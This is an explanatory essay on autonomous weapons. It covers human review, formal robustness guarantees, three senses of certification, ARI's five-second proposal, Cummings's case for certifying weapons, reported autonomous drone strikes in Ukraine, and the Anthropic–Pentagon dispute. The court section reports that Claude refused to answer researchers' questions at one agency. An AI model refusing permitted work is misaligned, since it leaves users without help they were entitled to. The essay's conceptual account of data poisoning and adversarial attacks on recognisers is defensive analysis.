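# Combining Formal Guarantees with Human Review in Autonomous Weapons Decisions

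## Autonomous weapons, human review and formal guarantees

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without a person carrying out those steps. The definition includes any weapon that does this, however simple its workings. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, lists mines, the guns that defend warships against missiles, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to strike. The person who activates such a weapon does not choose the particular object it will hit or when it will strike. The weapon compares its sensor data with a target profile, a general description such as the radar signature and speed of a type of missile, and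 strikes when the two match.

Some newer systems use machine learning to recognise targets, which they can get wrong or an enemy can trick them into getting wrong. One proposed safeguard combines human review with a formal guarantee. In human review, a person examines each target that the system proposes and can reject it before any force is used. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property under stated assumptions. For instance, an engineer might prove that a drone's software never releases a weapon outside a given square of the map, provided that the drone's reading of its own position is correct. If an enemy makes that reading wrong by jamming or faking the position signal, the guarantee no longer applies, even though the proof is still valid.

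### The steps of an engagement

Take a drone that watches a road behind the front line with a camera. An engagement runs through six steps.

1. Detect: the software picks out a patch of the image that stands out from the road and marks it as an object.
2. Classify: the software gives the object a label, say "military truck", usually with a score for how well the image fits.
3. Nominate: the system proposes the truck for attack. The proposed target is a nomination.
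4. Approve: a person, or a rule in the software, turns the proposal into a decision to attack. Human review belongs here.
5. Fire: a person or the machine releases the weapon.
6. Assess: a person or the machine examines the result and settles whether to strike again.

A machine can take any of these steps, and the number it takes varies widely. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes computer vision that draws an operator's attention to notable objects but cannot act on them. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended American warships since 1980, is at the other end of the range. According to the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, it searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks for a kill with no operator input during the engagement.

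The six steps leave out much of the staff work. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, as Sari describes it, political leaders first decide which kinds of target the staff may consider. Analysts then identify and describe candidates, and each candidate goes through a validation review to determine whether it is a lawful military objective and whether an attack would comply with the rules of engagement. NATO staffs use "nominate" for a stage after this review, when they put validated targets forward for attack, whereas a target nominated by a machine has not been through such a review. Finally, the crew about to fire must obtain positive identification, which means establishing that the object in front of them is the validated target. For unexpected targets, commanders apply the same criteria in a shorter and less formal sequence. Sari finds automated tools at every stage of this process,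 but no existing system that automates all of it. Even with Phalanx, people decide beforehand what the gun should treat as a threat and when to switch it on.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms describe the person's role at the approval step. A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval before it acts. A system with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it, and one with a human out of the loop acts without approval or supervision.

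Ukraine uses the first two arrangements side by side. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, contrasts Avengers, a platform that finds Russian equipment in drone and camera footage, with Octopus, a drone that intercepts other drones. Avengers does not fire weapons; it can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and people validate the targets. Octopus needs no approval for each intercept, because in a mass attack waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than it prevented. At its full rate, Avengers identifies one asset about every 50 seconds, day and night, so the value of human review depends heavily on how many analysts share the work and how long each has to examine a target.

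*Warfare* (2026), an encyclopaedia entry, describes the difference between on and out of the loop as one of degree. It gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within an area. A commander can turn the gun off, but that hardly amounts to supervising its shots. The entry also puts Phalanx out of the loop, because a person's ability to monitor and react falls far short of the machine's. The ICRC describes such guns as human-supervised, because an operator can cancel or suspend an attack. Both descriptions are accurate, since the terms indicate who has the authority to intervene but not whether that person could do so in time.

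The phrase "human review of an autonomous weapon" is also awkward, because a weapon that physically cannot fire until a person approves the target falls outside the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon. Many systems, however, could run with or without that approval depending on a setting. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the UN expert talks in Geneva recorded in September 2026 that the group's working definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed to do. On that reading, a drone that can attack alone is still an autonomous weapon when its owner has it wait for approval. The chair also said that a commander who identifies a particular enemy formation and sends a weapon against it has selected the target, whereas one who sends the weapon to look for trucks has chosen only a category and left the weapon to select the target.

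### Written rules and learned ones

Older air defences work by rules that people wrote. Israel's Iron Dome locates objects by radar and uses features such as direction and speed to determine whether each is a viable target. An engineer can read such a rule, dispute its threshold and test what happens just above and below it.

In learned recognition, by contrast, developers show a model a large collection of labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until it labels most of the images correctly. Nobody writes down what a truck looks like; the decision rule is contained in the numbers, and reading them one by one explains very little. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces the shift from written rules to learned ones in military decision support, the software that advises commanders. Systems of the 1970s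 relied on intricate decision trees, while their successors learn patterns from data and can pick out soldiers, tanks and aircraft in live sensor feeds.

Whether a weapon's targeting rule is written or learned does not by itself determine how safe the weapon is. Mines follow about the simplest rule possible, yet the ICRC judges their humanitarian results unacceptable. Ship-defence guns have a better record largely because navies use them against missiles and other plainly military objects, mostly with no civilians nearby and an operator watching. Learned recognition changes the range of things a weapon can look for, and therefore the places where an army might want to use it. It also removes the easiest way to check the weapon, which was to read its rule.

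Discussions of learned recognition often raise two kinds of failure. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err. Even a change too faint for a person to see when comparing the two images may switch the model's answer from "truck" to "bus". In the field, an enemy would more likely alter the object than the image file, for example by painting a pattern on the truck's roof. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the conditions in which it is used. For example, a model trained on summer photographs may do badly in snow. Distribution shift can happen without an enemy's involvement, but an enemy can also cause it by using a new kind of camouflage net.

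The ICRC lists darkness, weather, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) and adversarial attack among the things a user must understand before relying on an autonomous weapon. It also argues that hostile interference makes these weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. Most acceptance trials take place in peacetime conditions, so approvals based on them may overestimate how reliable a weapon will be in combat.

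### Three rules of the law of war

A wrong label matters most at the approval step, where international humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, applies to the decision to attack. Three of its rules come up often.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Under the principle of proportionality, they must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The principle of precautions requires them to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including verifying that the target is lawful.

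All three questions depend on more than the shapes in an image. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Civilians fleeing in trucks of the same shape could also trigger it. A classifier might correctly label every vehicle as a truck, and the weapon could still strike civilians.

### Three meanings of "certified"

People in this debate use the word "certified" for three quite separate things, and confusion between them does real harm to arguments about safeguards.

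A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier's answer for one image stays the same under every change up to a stated size, such as brightening or darkening each pixel by no more than two steps on a 256-level scale. The proof does not establish whether the original answer was correct.

In certification by testing, officials approve a whole system because it met a performance standard in trials. This produces a record of performance and an official's signature, but not a mathematical proof. American policy takes this general form. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not forbid weapons that select and engage targets on their own, but officials must certify that the weapons meet its standards.

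The word's third sense is a commander's confirmation that a particular target is legitimate. Military doctrine uses the terms "validation" and "positive identification" for the parts of this confirmation. The commander certifies a fact about the truck and its use, without necessarily certifying anything about the software.

Suppose the drone's camera detects a vehicle on the road and the classifier labels it "military truck". Any one of the three kinds of certification can hold in this case while the other two fail.

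In one version of the case, the vehicle belongs to a baker who is driving his family away from the fighting. The classifier labels it incorrectly, but a robustness certificate for the image is still valid because no change to the image of the stated size would alter the label. The certificate proves only that the error is stable under such changes. The software is also a prototype that failed its trials. A commander who studied the footage would see mattresses on the roof and refuse to confirm the target.

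In a second case, a different system classifies the same baker's truck. The army approved this system after it labelled 96 of every 100 vehicles correctly, but it mislabels his truck. The image also lies so close to the classifier's dividing line that a slight change would flip the label, so no certificate of the stated size is possible, and the commander again refuses. The system's approval is still valid because the standard it met allows four errors in every 100 vehicles.

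In the last version, the truck carries mortar rounds, and a reconnaissance team has watched soldiers load them. The commander confirms the truck as a military objective. The software has not passed any trial, and a tiny change to its input would make it classify the truck as a bus, but neither defect affects whether the truck is a military objective.

A certificate, an approval and a commander's confirmation also stay valid for different lengths of time. A certificate covers one image and one classifier, and it holds as long as neither changes. An approval becomes outdated when the software or the surroundings change. A commander's confirmation may be valid for only minutes, because a target's status can change. The ICRC notes, for example, that a civilian vehicle requisitioned by soldiers is a military objective only while they use it for military purposes.

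### The pairing of proof and reviewer

The baker's truck suggests why somebody might want both a proof and a human reviewer. A reviewer is unlikely to notice an alteration too faint to see, but a certificate can establish that no such alteration, up to a stated size, changed the classification. The certificate doesn't cover the mattresses, which the reviewer may well notice. There are already reasons to doubt, however, that each can cover what the other misses. A plywood dummy can pass for a truck with both the classifier and the reviewer, and no certificate about small pixel changes applies to it. A reviewer who approves whatever the system recommends also won't catch the errors that the certificate leaves out.

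Weapons policy has paid little attention to pairing a mathematical certificate for the recogniser with a person who reviews its nominations. Most policy texts ask for testing and human control, and few mention mathematical certificates. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation at the Geneva talks asked for realistic simulations and for systems predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the negotiators to keep provisions that allow only a human to change a system's targets and that allow people to deactivate it. The ICRC wants limits on targets, area and duration, together with effective supervision. For years the phrase for the human role in these talks was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but the text of September 2026 has "control and human judgment". *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite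 lack of binding treaty mandate* (Anews, 2026) reports that in November governments gave themselves two more years to work out an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

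## The case for requiring both guarantees and human review

Supporters of requiring both point out that machines and people tend to fail for different reasons. Machine-learned recognition fails when an enemy deceives it or when conditions differ from its training data. Human reviewers make mistakes when target nominations arrive too quickly or in too great a number to examine properly. Cools and Maathuis (2024), in *Trust or Bust*, found both kinds of failure in a review of 45 articles on autonomous weapons. Engineers cannot fully assure a weapon's reliability in combat, because its subsystems interact unpredictably and it may meet unexpected situations. Operators may accept a machine's unjustified decisions, or trust the machine so little that they constantly override it.

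The two checks can catch some of each other's errors, and they can also help each other more directly. For example, a reviewer who knows that developers never tested the recogniser in snow has a reason to look closely at a target nominated in snow. But that knowledge is of little use unless the reviewer has the time and authority to act on it.

*Hands on the Trigger*, published in April 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes a detailed version of this argument. ARI worries that armies are moving learned recognition out of air defence and into ground fighting and cities. It doesn't object to autonomy as such, which it describes as half a century old in weapons like Phalanx and the Patriot air-defence missile. Its main example of distribution shift is Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery. Maven's vision software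 had learned from Middle Eastern imagery, mostly of Afghanistan. When American staff tried to use it to follow refugee movements in Ukraine at the start of the Russian invasion, it was little use, and they had to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

ARI also describes two ways an enemy can attack a recogniser. In data poisoning, the enemy tampers with the training images so that the finished model consistently makes mistakes, such as identifying civilian vehicles as military ones. The enemy can also alter the object to be recognised. Researchers have made an image-recognition system read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign by sticking pieces of tape on it. ARI concludes that people must stay in or on the loop because they can recognise attacks that algorithms cannot. Tape on a sign would fool few drivers, but people cannot recognise the faintest alterations, and ARI accepts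 that an operator cannot detect a poisoned model in real time. Those cases call for checks on the machine and its training data, so ARI's examples support combining such checks with human review better than they support human review alone.

For its argument about human supervision, ARI relies mainly on two incidents in the Iraq war that began in 2003, in which Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. In the first, which destroyed a British Tornado, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The Army responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that firing would take a deliberate human step. In the second, a tactical director ordered the launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare, and the system fired automatically. ARI reads this as human supervision turning into approval of what the machine does. The second incident also suggests a use for formal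 guarantees, since a proof that no missile could launch without a separate firing command would have addressed the flaw that let an order to prepare cause a launch.

### The five-second rule and certification before purchase

ARI asks Congress to write two requirements into law. The better known one would give a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive this requirement when the mission made it necessary, but they would have to notify Congress under rules modeled on those for cyber operations and covert action. Defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay, such as those that stop incoming missiles, would be exempt as a category.

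The other requirement is that an AI system meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. The supplier would record the results in a model card, a standard document describing the model. The card would list the training data and its known gaps, the conditions in which testers had validated the system and those in which they expected it to perform worse, the failures they had seen, and the uses for which the system was not certified. ARI wants this done early because choices about data and design largely determine how well anyone can supervise the finished weapon.

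ARI asks for certification by testing, with extensive documentation. It does not ask for mathematical proofs, although a robustness certificate could serve as part of the evidence. Testing before a contract is signed could be difficult, because many weapons contracts pay for a system that does not exist yet, and a model may change after the award. A model card written before the award would need updating whenever the supplier retrained the model.

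### Where the five seconds come from

ARI justifies the five-second figure with a short argument about attention. It writes that people cannot build even a minimal understanding of a situation in less than about three seconds. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which more time adds little. Five seconds falls in the middle of that range. In support, ARI cites a 2017 laboratory study of automated driving by Lu, Coster and de Winter, and a 2011 Canadian defence report that compared aids for telling friend from foe in combat.

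The driving study examined how long drivers need to gain situation awareness, roughly a grasp of what is around them and what it is doing. The study is a reasonable place to look for evidence about sudden handovers from machine to person, but a reviewer of targets has a harder question to answer. A driver who takes back control must work out where the other vehicles are, and can see most of this from the driver's seat. The reviewer must judge whether a truck is a military objective. For the baker's truck, that means noticing the mattresses on the roof, checking what other sources report about traffic on the road, and considering who else is nearby. An enemy may also have arranged the scene to mislead the reviewer.

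All of these differences increase the time needed. The study therefore somewhat supports the claim that less than three seconds is too short for a targeting decision. It can't show that five seconds is enough, or that extra time stops helping after seven.

ARI's account of the Patriot raises a further difficulty for the proposed five-second window. ARI argues that when an engagement allows ten seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless, because the operator cannot absorb a recommendation and override it in time. The two figures measure slightly different things, since the Patriot crew's ten seconds covered everything from detection to impact, while the five seconds would be for the decision alone. This reduces the conflict, but a reviewer with exactly five seconds would still be working at close to the Patriot crew's pace.

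ARI calls the five-second figure a deliberately conservative minimum, at the bottom of the range in which human judgement is possible, and says that time is necessary but not sufficient. Operators also need training, a display that shows the basis for the machine's recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it. A legal minimum also risks becoming the normal allowance. A reviewer who spent exactly five seconds on each nomination could clear 720 an hour. At that rate, one person could lawfully approve 12,000 targets in less than 17 hours. Ukraine's Avengers platform identifies at most that many in a week.

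The proposal also doesn't say what the weapon should do if nobody responds within the five seconds. Holding fire would keep a human in the loop, while firing would leave the human only on the loop, with five seconds to intervene. ARI intends the rule to make semi-autonomous operation the default, which suggests that the weapon should hold fire, but a minimum delay does not by itself require anybody's approval, so Congress would have to add that requirement explicitly.

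Perhaps the rule's most useful effect would be to shift the burden of justification. Advocates of human control now have to argue for slowing a weapon down. Under ARI's rule, a commander who wanted a weapon to fire without the pause would have to use the waiver or show that the weapon belonged to an exempt category. How much this achieved would depend on how often commanders used the waiver. The pressure to use it would be greatest where jamming cuts the link to the operator, and a decision window of any length is no help to a reviewer who has lost the connection. ARI regards such missions as both the strongest case for autonomy and the most dangerous, since no one can call the weapon back.

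Deveraux (2026) takes a different view in *A Human-Centric Framework*, which the US Army War College published in January 2026. He argues that debates about the loop focus too much on the last moments of a strike. People also exercise control when they design a weapon, give it a mission and decide where and when to launch it, and he would count lawful planning by trained staff as the judgement that a launch requires. He, too, calls for "certification", but he means the training and qualification of the people who plan and launch attacks. His argument is strong for a known radar site in open country but weaker for the drone over the road, because the planners finish their work before the baker drives into view.

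### Which systems need the extra checks

A rule for every autonomous weapon would cover mines and ship-defence guns together with learned recognisers. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, propose a narrower trigger for enhanced oversight. A system would have to meet two criteria at once:

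- It needs machine learning in order to function, and the learned component brings risks such as misidentified targets, unpredictable escalation, decline after deployment or poor performance in unfamiliar surroundings.
- At least one capability that needs machine learning contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a person oversees it.

The Harpy, an Israeli munition from the late 1980s that homes in on radar signals, would fall outside the definition because its simple tracking behaves predictably. Avengers would probably fall inside it, even though it cannot fire, because the targets it nominates inform decisions about force. Simmons-Edler and colleagues classify systems by behaviour rather than by the usual loop labels because the same loitering munition may wait for approval on one mission and attack alone on the next. The criteria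 still leave room for dispute because an official has to decide whether a system poses the listed risks before the enhanced oversight begins, and in many cases only the testing that follows would reveal them.

That oversight would consist of performance benchmarks for the particular task, audits of failures, stress tests under distribution shift and monitoring after deployment. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also warn that if developers keep adjusting a model until it tests well in one setting, it may get worse in others, including ones in its training data. A recogniser trained on data from many climates but validated only in temperate Europe could perform poorly in the tropics.

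Their proposal supports testing more firmly than it supports human review. They reject a single human-in-the-loop rule for all systems and want governments to define sufficient oversight together through a standing forum. They also rank performance in real conditions above interpretability, because researchers have no settled way to measure interpretability in complex models. This is a good objection to ARI's explainability standard, since a procurement officer can hardly apply a standard without an agreed measure. For human review, however, they offer nothing a legislature could adopt now in place of the five-second rule.

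### Human authority as part of the design

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, treat human review as a problem of system design. They argue that having a person in the process is too weak a safeguard if that person has no practical way to question or stop the system. They ask for systems with contestability, traceability, an escalation structure and non-self-execution.

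In the drone example, contestability means the reviewer can reject the truck as a target without disrupting the rest of the mission. For traceability, the reviewer must be able to see which model and version produced the nomination, where the data came from and which rules applied. The escalation structure automatically refers the decision to a more senior officer if the truck is ambiguous or parked beside a school. Non-self-execution means the classifier's output can never release a weapon directly, however high its confidence score.

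Non-self-execution is the property best suited to a formal guarantee. An engineer could try to prove that the release mechanism responds only to a command from the approval station, which is much easier to state precisely than "meaningful human control". The proof would show that someone had pressed the button, but not that they had looked at the image. Applied literally, the property would rule out Phalanx and Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, so a law requiring it would need exemptions like ARI's.

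The proposal is untested. Wei and Shu present it as a conceptual argument and keep the technical details of their framework secret. Unlike ARI, they mainly want to stop commercial suppliers from controlling what a state can do with its military AI. Under their proposal, the state would own the rules, the logs and the final approval, and would treat each supplier's model as a replaceable part.

### What American purchasing rules check

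Existing American rules cover the testing half more fully. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software. They invented a programme called Targeting AI, which combines camera, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. They followed it through the pathway's planning phase and checked at each point whether the official documents specified what the programme office should write, decide or review. For comparison, they did the same with an ordinary application that plans fuel-efficient flights.

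Lugo and Davis rated the guidance for five concerns as explicit, partial or absent. They rated only the guidance on testing and assurance of the AI as explicit, and even that rating depended on supplementary guidance that a programme office might overlook. They rated the guidance on human oversight, data governance, cybersecurity and traceability, and long-term maintenance as partial. The Pentagon has published many principles on human oversight, but they found no fixed mechanism in the pathway's core instruction for verifying, before development begins in earnest, that a system makes meaningful oversight technically possible. For the flight planner, ordinary checks of whether the software worked were generally enough.

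A programme could therefore complete its planning with a detailed test strategy but no comparable plan for the human reviewer. This doesn't show that real programmes neglect oversight, since a careful office can add its own requirements. The programme was imaginary, and one of the two researchers made all the ratings. Their list of policy documents also omits Directive 3000.09, which requires a separate approval for autonomous weapons. Deveraux describes that directive as strict about development but offering little guidance on how commanders should use the finished weapon, so it may not fill the gap.

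### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over whether a supplier may insist on human involvement became public. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, had won one of four Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in the summer of 2025. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, wanted permission to use its contractors' models for "all lawful purposes". A letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), which is sharply critical of the department, describes this as a demand on its AI contractors generally. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

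The company's chief executive gave his reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that frontier AI systems are not reliable enough to power weapons that take people out of the loop entirely, and that the safeguards such weapons need do not exist. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He also wrote that he had offered the department joint research to improve reliability, but that it had not accepted. Better evidence of reliability could therefore, in principle, remove much of his objection to fully autonomous weapons.

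Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had "no interest" in using AI for either purpose, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain ‘risk’*. But the department would not let a company dictate the terms of operational decisions, since restrictions might jeopardise critical operations and put troops at risk. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth demanded unrestricted access for every lawful purpose.

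On the weapons themselves, the two sides claimed to want much the same thing for the present, but they disagreed about who should set the limit. Since Directive 3000.09 does not ban such weapons, a contract for all lawful purposes would allow them, and a spokesman's statement of present intentions would not bind the department later. The department also had a serious argument that a limit in a supplier's contract is not one that Congress has enacted, and that a disagreement about its meaning could arise in the middle of an operation. A statutory rule such as ARI's would avoid that problem because it would come from elected legislators and apply to every supplier.

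On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic repeated that using current models in fully autonomous weapons would endanger troops and civilians, and promised to go to court. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the formal letter had arrived on 4 March. He added that operational decisions belong to the military and that his exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

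The department had used two laws, and the courts reached different results on them. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under the narrower law, which concerns the risk that an adversary will compromise a system. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second law covers risks from "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent.

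The majority accepted the department's concern that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. Anthropic's position on the operation is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that the company had never objected to particular operations. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent. The majority's test was whether the department's concern was reasonable, and its ruling does not settle whether Claude would be reliable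 enough to control a weapon.

The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products, a spokesperson told MeriTalk (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television that the company was still "definitely" a risk and complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), are much wider than the two exceptions in Amodei's February statement. The court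 had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to agree.

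## The case for certifying the weapon instead of reviewing each attack

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, doubts that human review of a target moments before an attack is much of a safeguard. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons want "meaningful human control" over them. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Cummings objected that the phrase has no settled meaning. It could mean that a person launches the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away, or watches it until impact and can call it off. Either way, that person may be rushed, stressed and short of information. She proposed "meaningful human certification" instead.

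Her proposal divides target identification into two layers. In the strategic layer, a senior decision-maker determines that a building, vehicle or person is a legitimate target, and under what conditions. In the design layer, the weapon's makers and buyers must show that it identifies such targets better than people would in similar circumstances and responds better to unexpected events. "Certification" therefore has two meanings in her article, since the decision-maker certifies the target by confirming it as a commander, while the makers and buyers certify the weapon by testing it.

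Under this arrangement nobody has to approve each nomination. Cummings thought armies would be obliged to use a weapon if it proved better than people. She also wanted to abolish the indemnity that protects American weapons manufacturers after battlefield accidents, so that companies as well as armies would answer for what they had certified.

### Two mistakes by people

Cummings based her argument on two American operations. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a satellite-guided US Air Force bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process did not catch the error.

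Planners usually work on a fixed target like that warehouse for days or weeks. A team picks the target, and a senior official approves it after consulting lawyers. The pilot then mainly has to bring the bomb to its release point while watching for enemy missiles. Cummings concluded that the pilot adds little judgement at that stage and that a Tomahawk cruise missile does the job better. A Tomahawk can strike within metres of its aim point from more than 1,000 miles away, using a digital map of the scene and no machine learning.

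The embassy bombing supports only part of this argument. The pilot was no safeguard, but the mistake was made in the strategic layer, where Cummings wants humans to decide. Even a thoroughly certified missile would have hit the embassy. She accepts that people make mistakes in this layer but replies that it is at least clear who is accountable. Similar errors may still be happening. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, describe an American strike on a school in the Iran war that allegedly relied on out-of-date data. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people overseeing it missed the error.

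The Tomahawk is also an awkward example. A person has already chosen the building it will hit, so a missile used this way is not an autonomous weapon by the usual definition.

Cummings's other case involved moving targets. On 14 April 1994, American F-15 fighters enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq came across two US Army Black Hawks. The pilots mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the Black Hawks to enter the zone, but a colleague on the same aircraft, who was in contact with the fighters, did not know this. One government investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

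The fighter pilots were in the loop and had full authority to hold fire, but the safeguard failed. A recogniser that could reliably distinguish a Black Hawk from a Hind might have saved 26 lives. It would not have fixed the breakdown between the controllers, and a weapon that identified aircraft only by shape could still attack a friendly helicopter of a type that both sides fly.

### What has changed since 2019

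In 2019 Cummings did not think machines were ready for moving targets. Her example was a deep-learning system that could label a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in normal positions but not when a simulator showed them at odd angles. A bus on its side is rare on an ordinary road but typical of a battlefield. The American military had spent 20 years or more on automated target recognition, and the systems still raised too many false alarms. Engineers could not predict when a vision system would misidentify something, so they did not know how to test for it. She did not expect any machine-learned system to meet her standard soon, and wrote that nobody was using offensive autonomous weapons in changing battlefield conditions.

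Her description of the battlefield is now out of date. The Financial Times article *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* describes the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone that uses computer vision to seek and strike 47 preset categories of military equipment, as well as infantry. Developers also have much better training material. In August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, and Cole and Wilkinson explain that this will let it train military systems on battlefield data. The data should include many of the wrecked and overturned vehicles that Cummings worried about.

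It is harder to tell whether any of these weapons would pass her test. International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports developers' argument that self-targeting drones can be more precise than a human remote pilot under battlefield conditions, but gives no figures. An army's use of a weapon does not show that the weapon has passed either, because an army short of soldiers might reasonably choose a drone that makes more mistakes than a good operator would.

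### Jamming, speed and the shortage of operators

The war in Ukraine adds a practical argument to Cummings's. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control.

Speed is an older problem. Cummings noted that even an attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and act on it. Automatic air defences can respond faster. A research note by POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, cites an estimate that 89 countries use them.

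Drone operators are also scarce, and their work is dangerous. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its operators in a week, according to The Cipher Brief. Front-line units commonly have only 50 to 60% of their authorised strength. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov wants to take drone operators off the battlefield.

Some of these pressures favour autonomy more than others. Fedorov's near-term goal is to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country, which would protect them and keep human review in place. Ukraine has already held front-line positions for 45 days with armed ground robots that people controlled from safety. Reaction time matters most against incoming missiles and drones, and much less against a truck on a road, where an attacker can often wait a few seconds. Jamming is the strongest practical argument for autonomy, since neither more staff nor safer premises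 will restore a broken link. But a drone that loses contact can also abandon its attack, so a commander has to choose between an unreviewed attack and a missed opportunity. Certification would help with that choice if it came with a trustworthy error rate.

### Two attacks in Ukraine

In June 2026 New Scientist reported a Ukrainian test of drones that attacked with no human involvement after launch. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the drone maker Aero Center, had described the test at a press event organised by a Ukrainian embassy, saying it took place two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a fully autonomous mode that Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator", with instructions to destroy whatever their recognition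 software found in a set area. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Afterwards the team sent piloted drones to inspect the area.

According to 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, Kokhanovskyy summed up the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The article adds that nobody has published footage or other direct proof. Small Wars Journal (2026) also qualifies its report with "if true".

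We know that a manufacturer with an interest in autonomous drones has publicly described such a test. If the inspection found what he says it found, it is reasonable to infer that the drones caused the deaths. There is much less evidence that the software identified its targets correctly. The reports do not cover what the remaining drones hit, which objects the software detected but did not attack, or whether anyone checked the area for civilians beforehand. Kokhanovskyy said that Ukraine has not used the method widely because its defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, but that officials were discussing with manufacturers whether to relax the rule.

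There is more physical evidence for a Russian attack on 6 July 2026, when a small drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that operators sent the drone towards the station and its software then chose a target itself. Its developers had apparently trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded short of its target.

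The deaths, date and place are not in doubt, but the drone's autonomy is inferred from several clues. Investigators found drones with cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contacting an operator. According to Proto Thema's *Πόλεμος στην Ουκρανία*, the fatal drone flew with about five others, none of which emitted radio signals. A recovered module contained unencrypted images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own.

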